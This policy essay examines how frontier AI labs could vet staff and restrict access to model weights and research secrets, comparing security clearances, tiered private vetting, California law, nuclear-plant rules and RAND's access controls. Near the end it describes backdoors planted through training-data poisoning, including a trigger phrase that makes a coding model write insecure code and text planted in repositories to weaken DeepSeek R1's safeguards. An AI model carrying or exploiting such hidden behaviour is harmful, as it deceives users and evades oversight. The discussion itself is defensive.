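The agency looks first at who runs the company. The senior executive, the chair of the board, the facility security officer and the official in charge of the insider-threat program must all be US citizens cleared to the same level as the facility. The board can formally exclude other directors from classified information instead of having them cleared.

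The company also has to disclose foreign ownership, control or influence, including foreign shareholders, lenders, directors and sources of income. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign party has. For a small shareholder with no board seat, a board resolution that keeps it away from classified work may be enough. If a foreign company owns the whole business, the agency may require that cleared Americans vote the owner's shares. Leading AI labs have raised money from state-backed funds in the Gulf, so they would face a substantive review, though minority stakes would probably lead to the milder measures.

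Once cleared, a contractor has to run an insider-threat program under a named senior official and train cleared employees to recognise warning signs. It must also report suspicious contacts and adverse information about cleared staff to the government. If a manager learned that a cleared engineer had a serious gambling debt, for example, the lab would have to report it.

These duties apply only to the classified work, so they would not cover a commercial model that the same lab trains in an ordinary office. To protect commercial weights and research this way, an agency would have to persuade the lab to sign a classified contract that covers them, for example one in which the agency pays for the model's development and takes control of the results.

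Congress could go further by statute, as it has for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "Restricted Data" from the moment it is created, even if its creator has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". How far the Act reaches into private research is unsettled. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A law that made certain AI training methods born secret would face the same constitutional question, and it would apply to a field with far more people.

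The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Nevo cites, offers a less drastic precedent. Operators of civilian nuclear plants must investigate people before giving them unescorted access, assess them psychologically and keep watching their behaviour. Federal law gives the operators access to FBI criminal-history checks. The operator decides whom to admit, and the worker doesn't need a security clearance. A similar law for AI labs would address the complaint about California's rules without classifying any models, but it would not by itself give labs access to intelligence files.

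Any American scheme would also have to account for Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London. British staff there could not ordinarily get US clearances, so the two governments would have to agree on whose vetting to accept.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

People who favour clearances can point to a large scientific workforce that already has them. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons, have roughly 40,000 staff. The Department of Energy owns the sites, but contractors run them and employ the staff. The department grants its own clearances, Q and L, which are roughly equivalent to Top Secret and Secret. Staff in some sensitive positions also take polygraphs.

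The laboratories also do a great deal of open science. Fences, guards and badge readers keep people without clearances out of the secure areas, and classified computers run on separate networks. Reviewers check papers before scientists publish them. At Livermore, the El Capitan supercomputer runs classified weapons simulations, while Tuolumne, a smaller machine of the same design, is available for unclassified research. Livermore and Sandia share an open campus outside the main security perimeter, where foreign scientists can visit and collaborate. A foreign researcher can therefore contribute to fusion or materials science without access to weapons work.

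The national laboratories show that good scientists will work under clearances, at least when the mission and the equipment are attractive enough. Nevo borrows their arrangement for SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run through similar partnerships. Only vetted people needed to run a site could enter it. He expects construction to cost tens of billions of dollars. His plan puts the computers that hold the model weights inside these secure sites, whereas Aschenbrenner would put the researchers there too.

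The Manhattan Project and the defence industry are imperfect comparisons for AI labs. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points out that a few government laboratories drove the Manhattan Project's research, and that the government is the defence industry's ultimate customer. Private companies drive frontier AI and sell it mostly to other private companies. AI labs also have to run their models for customers every day, while a weapons laboratory can keep its product locked up for decades.

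It would also be harder to separate open from secret work in AI than in warhead design, a fairly distinct subject that many physicists never touch. At an AI lab, the method that makes the next model better at chemistry may also make it better at writing advertisements. If officials classified the method, most of the lab's research could become secret, but if they classified only the weapons-related results, the secrets Aschenbrenner cares most about would remain unclassified.

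Vetting did not keep spies out of the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. So did Theodore Hall, an American who arrived at eighteen. Both worked behind guarded fences under strict secrecy rules. We can't tell from their cases how many other spies the vetting deterred or turned away, but they show that a foreign service needs only one or two successes against a project of this kind.

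Aschenbrenner cites the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and most resisted before secrecy prevailed. The episode is a good example of scientists underestimating a military threat. It supports keeping research secret much more directly than it supports having the state vet researchers, because the secrecy of 1940 came largely from physicists and journal editors agreeing to hold papers back, before the Manhattan Project existed.

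### What the government has done

In October 2024, the Biden administration moved to give AI companies more help against spies. ASIS International's *How the Biden Administration Memo Affects Private Sector* describes a national security memorandum that made threats to the American AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority and directed officials to work with developers on security.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to partner with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting". This is the closest the government has come to what Nevo proposes. But it doesn't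 mention clearances, and companies can decline, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes.

The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October. Section 4(c) does not require them to announce a partnership or publish its terms, so they could have begun helping a lab vet its staff without telling the public. But the passing of the deadline doesn't show that they did.

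The day after the deadline, President Trump confirmed Jay Clayton as head of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton is also responsible for the guidelines on who gets a clearance. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists Scott Kupor among the force's other leaders. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets suitability standards for federal employees. Because Clayton and Kupor hold these roles, few groups in Washington would be better placed than the force to write vetting rules for AI labs.

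The government may not want to require clearances for AI lab staff. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave most management of AI risks to the industry, according to To Thema Online's *Ο Τραμπ διόρισε τον Τζέι Κλέιτον «τσάρο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ΗΠΑ*. The force has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Cybernews says its charter asks for ways to strengthen the federal response to breaches and other incidents "under existing authorities". Those authorities don't let the government demand clearances from people who train commercial models.

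Clayton has talked about spies in the labs since the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder. After the force's first meeting in mid-October, he told CNBC that companies and the government "need to be wary" of espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). He cited the case to show how far people will go to catch up with the United States, though he did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The force has since set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

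The Justice Department has its own task force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche created in a memo dated 13 October, the day the department announced Alfozan's arrest. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its six functions, which include organising AI cases across the department, recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on how to judge companies' compliance measures. None involves vetting lab staff. The FBI and the National Security Division are members, so the task force could well improve prosecutions of insiders, but that only helps after someone has come under suspicion. One of its co-chairs spoke of pressing companies to maintain internal safeguards, by which he meant safeguards over how their AI systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

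All of this falls well short of what Aschenbrenner expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the essay's dated forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls have replaced much of the security response Aschenbrenner predicted.

### Who would decide who may do research

If a researcher needs a clearance to work on frontier models, the officials who grant clearances control who can do that research. In 1954, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, after a hearing that examined his left-wing associations and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022, long after his death, because the process had been flawed.

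More recently, in April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm, pending a review. The firm employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had publicly contradicted Trump about the 2020 election. Losing a clearance is hard to challenge in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should generally leave the merits of such decisions to the executive branch.

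AI companies already have reason to worry about this kind of power. NSPM-11 offers them help with security, but it also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, as the administration alleges Anthropic did, according to Breaking Defense. A week after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic cut off all users, including its own foreign staff, because it could not screen them by nationality, according to Just Security. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A lab in a dispute with the government would be in an even weaker position if the government could also suspend its researchers' clearances.

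*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 critique, argues that describing AI as a national security contest helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims only to describe. Clearances could contribute, since a lab whose researchers all answer to the security agencies will look like a weapons programme to Beijing. Aschenbrenner replies that the race will come anyway, and that secrecy gives the leading country time to be careful. He argues that it would need a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, to slow down for safety.

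His best reply on government control is that officials will demand a security crackdown once they grasp what the technology can do, and that a lab that has prepared gradually will suffer less than one that has to change everything at once. This argument has some merit. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which studies how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, finds that the clearance process is not suited to admitting large numbers of them quickly. Rules that officials write in an emergency would also probably protect researchers less than rules that Congress had time to debate.

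If the government intends to refuse a clearance to a defence contractor's employee, it normally has to give written reasons, and the employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Most lab employees don't have these rights when their own company takes away their access. A statute for AI labs could strengthen them and bar officials from considering a researcher's views on AI policy.

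The effect of being refused a clearance would still depend largely on how many people needed one. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of any given breakthrough. If only they and the few who can copy the weights needed clearances, someone who was refused could still do plenty of useful research at the same company. But elsewhere in the same chapter he proposes clearances for all research staff, and under that rule a refusal would shut a person out of every frontier lab in the country.

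## The case for graduated vetting run by the labs

Supporters of graduated vetting want labs to check each employee in proportion to the harm that person could do. An employee who moves model weights between data centres would face closer checks than one who writes advertisements for a chatbot. Supporters think labs can do most of this vetting themselves, without government clearances.

The federal government already sets the level of vetting for each of its jobs by how much damage someone in that job could do, according to its *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. Agencies also investigate many people who never see classified information. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes "public trust" positions, which require vetting but not a clearance. Poor judgment or misconduct in these positions could damage government operations. A lab could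 likewise vet its staff strictly without any of its work becoming classified.

In some ways a lab is better placed than a government agency to vet its staff. It knows which engineer can reach which system, and it can change that access the same day. It can vet a Canadian or Indian researcher, whom the clearance rules would normally exclude. It can start without a new statute, and its researchers would not depend on an official's goodwill to keep working. But a lab has no intelligence files, and it may vet a star researcher less thoroughly if it is eager to hire them.

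### The SL5 standard's five tiers

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan of this kind in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants labs to be able to reach Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their contributions, but note that neither necessarily endorses the whole text. The standard is a draft (version 0.1) that no lab has to follow.

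Under the plan, a lab assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the job gives to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians who handle model weights. The lab reviews the levels every year and whenever a job changes significantly.

Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire. The lab checks it against sources a private company can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview the person and their references.

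The lab then rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and more often at each higher level, reaching every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour triggers a warning. The government now asks for an updated questionnaire only every five years, as Walsh and colleagues explain. But its continuous vetting draws on terrorism records and reports of suspicious financial activity, which a lab cannot search, and frequent rescreening only partly makes up for this.

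Starting everyone on a form like the SF-86 is odd for a graduated scheme, because a receptionist would have to disclose much of the same personal history as someone with custody of the model weights. The lab would also hold a file on the private difficulties of its entire staff. Spies could steal that file, just as they could steal SF-86s held by the government, and the July 2026 break-in at OpenAI suggests that the file would not necessarily be safer at a lab. A shorter form for the lower tiers would reduce the danger.

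The standard allows new staff provisional access before their vetting is finished if the lab adds "compensating controls", and leaves the details to a separate framework document. Some government agencies similarly grant an interim clearance after the first database checks, and can withdraw it at any time. At a lab, a new engineer might work under escort for the first few months, or write code that a colleague has to approve before it runs. These controls need to be in place from the first day, because withdrawing access later would be little use if the engineer had already copied something.

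Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure this is enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether SL5 requires the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. A later revision, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, gives labs two options for vetting people with unescorted access to the weights. A lab could enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates these people and decides whether to clear them. The task force thinks this would give the strongest assurance, though it may need a new law. Otherwise, the lab could use the SenL tiers on its own, ideally with some information from the government. The task force describes vetting at the highest tiers as "an active area of research", so neither option is ready.

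This doubt is well founded. Lyons (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Stealth Stealing* that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme affiliated with the Chinese military. The company can ask, but a foreign agent will lie, and the interviewer has nothing to check the answer against.

Thiergart and colleagues respond partly by relying less on vetting. They require two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian if the operation involves weights. They say this requirement matters more because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries.

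### A lighter scheme with three tiers

Just Security's July 2026 article proposes a simpler system, in which a lab would only confirm most staff's citizenship or immigration status and check their names against government lists. The lab would look more closely at people who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would review their "substantive contacts" with certain foreign countries.

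That term comes from the government's arms-export rules. It covers regular travel to the countries in question, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, ongoing business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a person might pass technology on. Nationality alone does not bar someone from access under those rules, and the reviewer looks at the person's conduct and contacts.

The strictest checks would apply to the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. A lab would adapt the government's adjudicative guidelines for them, using a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. Just Security sensibly includes people who can disable safeguards, because they may be able to do great harm without copying anything.

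Thiergart and colleagues' scheme is meant to stop a powerful state from stealing or corrupting a model. The scheme in Just Security's article is mainly meant to keep foreign staff at work while the lab complies with export law, so its middle tier concentrates on foreign ties. An American engineer with large gambling debts and no contacts abroad could easily pass that review, because the lab would ask about debts only when vetting someone for the top tier.

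A contacts review also needs a rule for weighing the contacts it finds. A researcher who calls her parents in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, as do many other good researchers. Without such a rule, a lab's managers may find it safer to refuse her, and the decision would then rest on nationality after all.

### One lab, tier by tier

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees. The staff numbers and jobs in this table are illustrative, and the last column follows the standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Each level includes the duties of the levels below it.

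| Level | Staff (illustrative) | Jobs (illustrative) | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | 1,200 | Sales, finance, recruiting | Private SF-86, standard nondisclosure agreement, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits |
| SenL-2 | 900 | Product engineering | Broadly the same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | 600 | Research on training methods | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
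| SenL-4 | 250 | Running training systems, security engineering | Interviews with the person and their references, notice of travel, two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | 50 | Custody of model weights | Intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

A product engineer at SenL-2 who wants to join a research team would have to go through screening again first. She would have to declare any consulting work for a foreign company, and the lab might ask her to give it up. If she later applied to become a weight custodian, investigators would interview her and people who know her well. Most product engineers would never go through those interviews.

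Under Just Security's scheme, the 2,100 people in the two lowest levels would need only status and list checks. The 850 at SenL-3 and SenL-4 would also go through the contacts review, and the 50 custodians would get full vetting. But a lab can keep its vetting small only if it also strictly limits access. If it let all its staff try new models before release, which is an easy way to find faults, nearly everyone would need a contacts review.

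The SL5 standard also has a staffing problem. Thiergart and colleagues would put every computer on the protected network inside secured areas called Red Zones. Only SenL-5 staff could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even SenL-4 staff would need a SenL-5 escort the whole time. If all 850 people at SenL-3 and SenL-4 worked on that network, each of the 50 custodians would have to escort 17 of them all day.

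No lab could work like that, so it would have to either move most of its researchers up to SenL-5 or keep most of its research off the protected network. Moving the researchers up would bring back strict vetting for nearly everyone, while keeping the research off the network would leave the research methods less well protected. The SL5 Task Force's later revision refers only to unescorted access to the enclaves, the isolated parts of the network that hold the weights. If the task force means to narrow the escort rule in the same way, the top tier could stay small.

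The criminal case against Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files on AI supercomputers, suggests where these tiers would help. He would probably have been at SenL-3 or above. He would probably have ignored a duty to report foreign contacts, but rescreening might have been more effective. Even on the slowest schedule, Google would have rescreened him at least once between his first upload in May 2022 and the upload it noticed in December 2023. An investigator might have discovered the Chinese company he had started, but not if the check came in 2022, before the company existed.

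The tiers would probably have been less useful in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. He worked on products, so his job would probably have put him in a low tier. A scheme that grades people by the access their job gives them will underestimate the risk from someone who gets access another way.

Graduated vetting may also underestimate the risk from people who know a great deal but never touch the weights, since much of what RAND calls algorithmic insight is in people's heads. Thiergart and colleagues count research among the assets a lab must protect, but they assign levels by access to models and infrastructure, so a theorist who understands the next training method might rank below an engineer who maintains the servers. A lab would have to assess what each person knows as well as what they can access, and reassess it as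 the research changed.

### California's law on background reports

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs the reports that outside firms write about a person's character, reputation and way of life. The rules on disclosure, consent and copies that Lyons complained about come from this act. A candidate who wins a lawsuit over a violation can recover at least $10,000, unless the case is a class action.

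These rules cause little trouble when a report covers degrees and past jobs, but they are awkward for counterintelligence. Suppose a lab hires a firm of former intelligence officers to look into an applicant. The firm learns from a confidential contact that the foundation that paid for the applicant's doctorate also recruits for a military institute. The applicant can read this in the report. An innocent scholar could then explain the connection, but an agent could tell his handlers what gave him away, and they could hide it better for the next applicant. They may also work out who the contact was.

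The law permits these assessments if the lab accepts that the candidate may read them, so Lyons overstates the obstacle when he says the law in effect prevents them. The notice and consent rules also don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects an employee of wrongdoing. The law's main duties apply to outside firms, so a lab that used its own investigators would avoid most of them, though it would normally still have to give the candidate copies of any public records it collected.

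None of this helps much with routine screening. A lab usually has no reason to suspect an applicant of anything, and few companies employ anyone who can do counterintelligence work. Other state laws add to the difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues say it is unresolved how far a lab can monitor staff under California's privacy law or the Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans.

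Lyons wants Congress to override the California act and give technology companies federal authority to check their employees for foreign influence. Under Just Security's narrower proposal, Congress would override only the procedural requirements that get in the way, and only for defined sensitive jobs in AI. If the government instead used Memorandum 11 to keep the intelligence and send the lab only a recommendation, the lab would have no secret report to hand over.

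Some of Lyons's other ideas would help labs without changing the California act. He proposes a public registry of organisations in the United States that receive material support from certain foreign governments. He would also let the government designate particular talent programmes and make it a crime to knowingly take money from them, which would give a company firm grounds to dismiss an employee paid by one. Because the registry and the designations would be public, a lab could show a candidate exactly what it had found. He also wants people under pressure from Beijing to have a safe way to report the coercion and get protection instead of prosecution.

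The first privacy argument for keeping the law is that investigators make mistakes. They confuse people who share a name, which happens often with Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, and the candidate is usually best able to spot the error. A firm that sells counterintelligence assessments also has an incentive to err toward flagging people, because its clients will be furious if it clears a spy but will probably never find out if it flags an innocent person.

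A mistake in a secret report would do unusual damage in this industry because there are only a handful of frontier labs. If several of them used the same firm, one mistaken report could end a researcher's career without the researcher ever learning why. Someone who suspected discrimination would also find it very hard to prove without seeing the report. Lyons insists that the target should be the Chinese party-state and not Chinese people, but Chinese applicants would have the most to lose if Congress let these reports stay secret.

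Privacy advocates can also point out that the clearance system normally offers contractors' employees written reasons and hearings. If Congress removed the California protections without replacing them, a candidate for a private job could have fewer rights than a candidate for access to state secrets. Neither Lyons nor Just Security explains what a rejected candidate would get in place of the report. A summary with the sources removed, and an appeal to someone outside the hiring team, would preserve much of what the law protects while keeping a spy from learning how the firm identified him. With those safeguards, Just Security's narrow override could be reasonable. Lyons's broader version is harder to defend because it would also remove protections from people whose jobs give them no access to anything worth stealing.

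### How nuclear power plants do it

The nuclear plants that Nevo cites as a precedent have vetted their own staff under federal rules for decades. In 1979 two employees at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia poured a corrosive chemical over new fuel assemblies and said they had done it to expose poor security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule on vetting plant workers in 1991 and rewrote it in 2009. The rule, 10 CFR 73.56, applies to anyone who wants unescorted access to a plant's protected areas. It also covers people who could affect safety or security through a computer, even from another site, which is the kind of access many AI engineers have.

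The applicant first consents to the investigation and provides a personal history. The operator confirms the applicant's identity, checks their past jobs and credit, and talks to people who know them. Under a companion rule, 10 CFR 73.57, the operator takes the applicant's fingerprints and sends them to the NRC, which obtains their criminal history from the FBI. The applicant also takes a standard personality test under the supervision of a psychologist or psychiatrist, who interviews them if the results raise concerns. An official at the operator then decides whether the applicant is trustworthy and reliable.

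Checks continue after the person starts work. Everyone with access learns to recognise worrying behaviour in colleagues and must report it, as well as any arrest of their own. Supervisors review each worker every year. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years for most staff, and every three years for people in critical jobs, such as control-room operators, armed guards and people who control the plant's important computer systems. The nuclear rules therefore have tiers as well, though everyone with unescorted access goes through a thorough first check.

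Nuclear workers have rights that AI staff might also want. An operator that refuses or withdraws access must tell the person why, let them respond and offer a review by a manager who did not make the original decision. Before refusing access because of an FBI record, the operator must let the person see the record and correct any mistakes. These rights are easier to grant at a power plant than at an AI lab because the plant's operator relies mostly on ordinary records and references. An operator that received a warning from a secret intelligence source would find them as hard to grant as an AI lab would.

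The system's effectiveness is hard to judge. NRC inspections and required operator audits give the public some assurance that companies carry out the checks, but they don't show how many saboteurs the checks have stopped. No insider is publicly known to have caused a radiation release at an American plant, but plants also have armed guards, locked areas and backup safety systems, and very few people may ever have tried.

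In at least one troubling case, an American labourer named Sharif Mobley passed the required checks and worked for contractors at several nuclear plants in the eastern United States between 2002 and 2008. Yemen detained him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Nobody has shown that he tried to damage a plant. He may have changed after he was hired, in which case the first background check could not have caught it, and the operators would have had to depend on his colleagues to notice something and report it.

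A power plant is also easier to protect in one respect, because its guards can search workers for tools or explosives, while a lab has no way to check whether a researcher is leaving with a training method in his memory. Watching for odd behaviour may do little to stop an engineer who acts normally and only wants to tell a friend what he knows.

The legal arrangement would transfer to AI labs more easily. Every plant operator has to follow the same rules, so none of them loses staff or time to a competitor that skips the checks. Operators also share records, which makes it hard for someone refused by one plant to get into another. AI labs would benefit from sharing too, since researchers often move between them. But with so few employers in the field, a wrong entry in a shared record could count against a researcher at all of them, so Congress would need to give people the right to see and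 challenge their records.

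## The case for limiting access instead of judging people

Clearances and graduated vetting both require someone to decide whether to trust a person. A third group of proposals is based on the assumption that nobody can make that judgment reliably. Under these proposals, a lab would organise its work so that no single employee could do great harm.

Vetting people's loyalty may not reveal the risk they pose, because they can help a foreign intelligence service without knowing it. RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" points out that a recruiter doesn't have to say who he works for. If an engineer thinks AI companies are too secretive, the recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness. If she thinks AI is advancing too fast, he can offer her a scheme that supposedly slows it down. An investigator who asked about her loyalties would find nothing wrong, because she has no wish to help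 a foreign state.

Unlike vetting, access limits can stop a theft even when the lab has misjudged the thief. Hardly anyone would rely on them alone, though, and RAND also wants labs to screen their staff.

### How the limits work

Under RAND's SL3 measures, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. They work through an interface instead, and RAND describes three kinds.

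One way to limit access is to let staff use the model only through a fixed set of functions that the security team has checked. A tester sends in text and gets text back. A researcher who wants to train the model further sends in data and correction signals and gets back the results of the calculation, while the weights stay on the server. The security team's check has to be careful, because a function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but an engineer could call it repeatedly until he had them all.

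Another way to limit access is to let researchers run any code they like but cap how much data can leave. In RAND's example, a server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. A thief could finish sooner by taking a compressed version or only part of the model, so RAND advises labs to assume that the useful portion is at least ten times smaller than the file. Copying a tenth of the file would still take more than 28 years.

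RAND also suggests a looser cap of one gigabyte a month per researcher, for a group of, say, 50. One researcher would need about eight years to copy out a tenth of the same model, but 50 together could do it in two months. The cap therefore works best when few people have an allowance and someone is watching for unusual use. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap, so that an attacker who takes over the software can't remove it.

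For work that needs unrestricted access to the weights, RAND suggests a room with no network connection, where engineers cannot bring storage devices in or out. RAND would let at most 100 people use the capped servers, 50 use the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. Each full copy would also need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Changes to sensitive code also need approval from at least two people, and the system must not have an emergency override that lets one person skip the rule. A corrupt engineer then has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and either attempt could expose him.

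Logs make it harder to get away with a theft, though they do not block one. RAND recommends that labs record sensitive actions in a system that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. If an administrator could delete the record of his own downloads, the log would neither deter him nor help investigators.

More recent guidance keeps these measures. Nevo wants labs to harden every interface to the weights, including those for insiders, against theft and "unilateral modification". RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide for AI developers in general, tells them to give each person only the access their job requires, limit who can start or change a training run, and keep backups of logs that nobody can alter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two-person access to the most sensitive research secrets at the fourth of their five security levels.

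### A thousand people or thirty

The more people have access, the more likely a foreign service is to recruit at least one of them. If it has the same chance, p, of recruiting each person in a given year, and each recruitment is independent, the chance that it recruits none of n people is (1 − p)^n. The chance that it recruits at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table uses an illustrative p of 0.1%, since probably nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of the real value.

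| People with access | Chance of at least one recruit in a year | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |

To lower the risk from 63% to 3% by vetting alone, a lab with 1,000 people would have to cut each person's chance of recruitment by about 97%, to roughly one in 33,000, which is a lot to expect from background checks.

The last column shows that two-person approval also depends on narrow access. If 1,000 people have access, the service has a 26% chance of recruiting two in the same year, although those two would also have to be able to approve each other's work. With 30 people, the chance is about one in 2,300.

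The independence assumption makes these figures too optimistic. Recruits can introduce their friends or tell a handler which colleague is in debt, and a round of layoffs can anger a whole team at once. The chance of two recruits in a group of 30 is therefore higher than the figure in the table.

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same when the group shrinks. But if only 30 people can reach the weights, a foreign service has good reason to identify them and concentrate on them. If that raised its chance of recruiting each person to 1%, the chance of recruiting at least one would be 26%. At about 3.3% each, it would be 63% again, and shrinking the group would not have reduced the risk on this measure. The other 970 people are harmless only if they have no other route to the weights.

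Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND argues that better interfaces reduce this conflict, because many researchers can then use a model without access that would let them take its weights.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

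These measures protect weights largely because weights are so big. The isolated room, for example, relies on people being unable to memorize or write down a terabyte of numbers, but they could carry out a training method that way. Even under RAND's 400-kilobyte cap, someone could send out a two-page description of a method in under a minute.

A researcher could explain a method over dinner without using the network. Nobody has to approve her conversations, and the access log would show only that she had opened documents she needed for her job. This is the most serious objection to relying on access limits, because the methods may be worth more to a foreign state than any one model.

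Labs can respond by separating projects, so that each person learns only what their own work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as the central principle for protecting research secrets. They illustrate it with an imaginary company where one team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

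If the company doesn't separate information between teams, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second security level, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who gives her a summary of the part she needs. At the third, each project has a code name, and the company logs the transfer and alerts its security staff because these two projects have never exchanged information before. At the fourth, two people must approve the summary, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At the highest level, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary reaches her on a storage device that two people handle together.

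From the second level on, Chen could tell a spy how the recipe responds to different data, but not how it works. A foreign service that wanted the recipe would have to recruit someone on the team that developed it, then recruit again for the next project. Limiting access also restricts what a planted agent can learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that such agents are hard to detect, so a defence that doesn't depend on detecting them is useful.

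But separation can't protect the recipe from the people who use it, and many methods are useful only if a lot of engineers can apply them. Separation works better for secrets that are too large to memorise, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. For the most sensitive methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still want cleared staff or an equivalent check, which they consider a more direct, though imperfect, defence against planted agents.

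Separation also has to cover a lab's own AI tools. A coding assistant that can search every project may reveal one team's secrets to another, even if neither team's staff can open the other's files. A lab that keeps much of its code in one shared repository, as OpenAI reportedly does, would have to divide the repository or restrict what people and AI tools can find in it.

### Administrators and saboteurs

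Access controls also need administrators to grant permissions, repair the interfaces and maintain the logs. Edward Snowden used an administrator's access to collect the secret documents he leaked from the National Security Agency.

A lab can divide this power. It can have one group grant access and another keep the logs, and it can make permissions expire unless someone renews them, as RAND recommends. But someone has to be able to change the system in order to repair it, so a few people will always have unusual power over it, and the lab will have to trust them to some extent.

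Sabotage is a different problem because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. RAND's capped server limits what leaves but lets researchers upload any code and data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish attacks that make a model less capable, which ordinary performance tests should reveal, from attacks that plant a hidden behaviour. For example, a coding model might write insecure software whenever it encounters a certain phrase but otherwise seem normal.

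Planting such a behaviour may take very little material. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to do this in models with up to 13 billion weights. The largest models have far more weights, but the number of documents needed barely changed with model size in the experiment.

Two-person approval helps if a saboteur has to change code or training settings. It helps less with poisoned data, because a reviewer is unlikely to notice a few hundred bad documents in an enormous collection. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want labs to record where their data came from, test the finished model for hidden behaviour and monitor it in use.

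Vetting staff doesn't stop outsiders from tampering with training data either. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. He didn't need a job at DeepSeek to do this, so no check on its employees would have stopped him.

### The cost to research

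Access limits can also get in the way of legitimate work. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools need full access to the weights and would break its SL3 rules. These include popular software for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. A lab that applied the rules without building replacements could hinder researchers who look for hidden behaviour in models.

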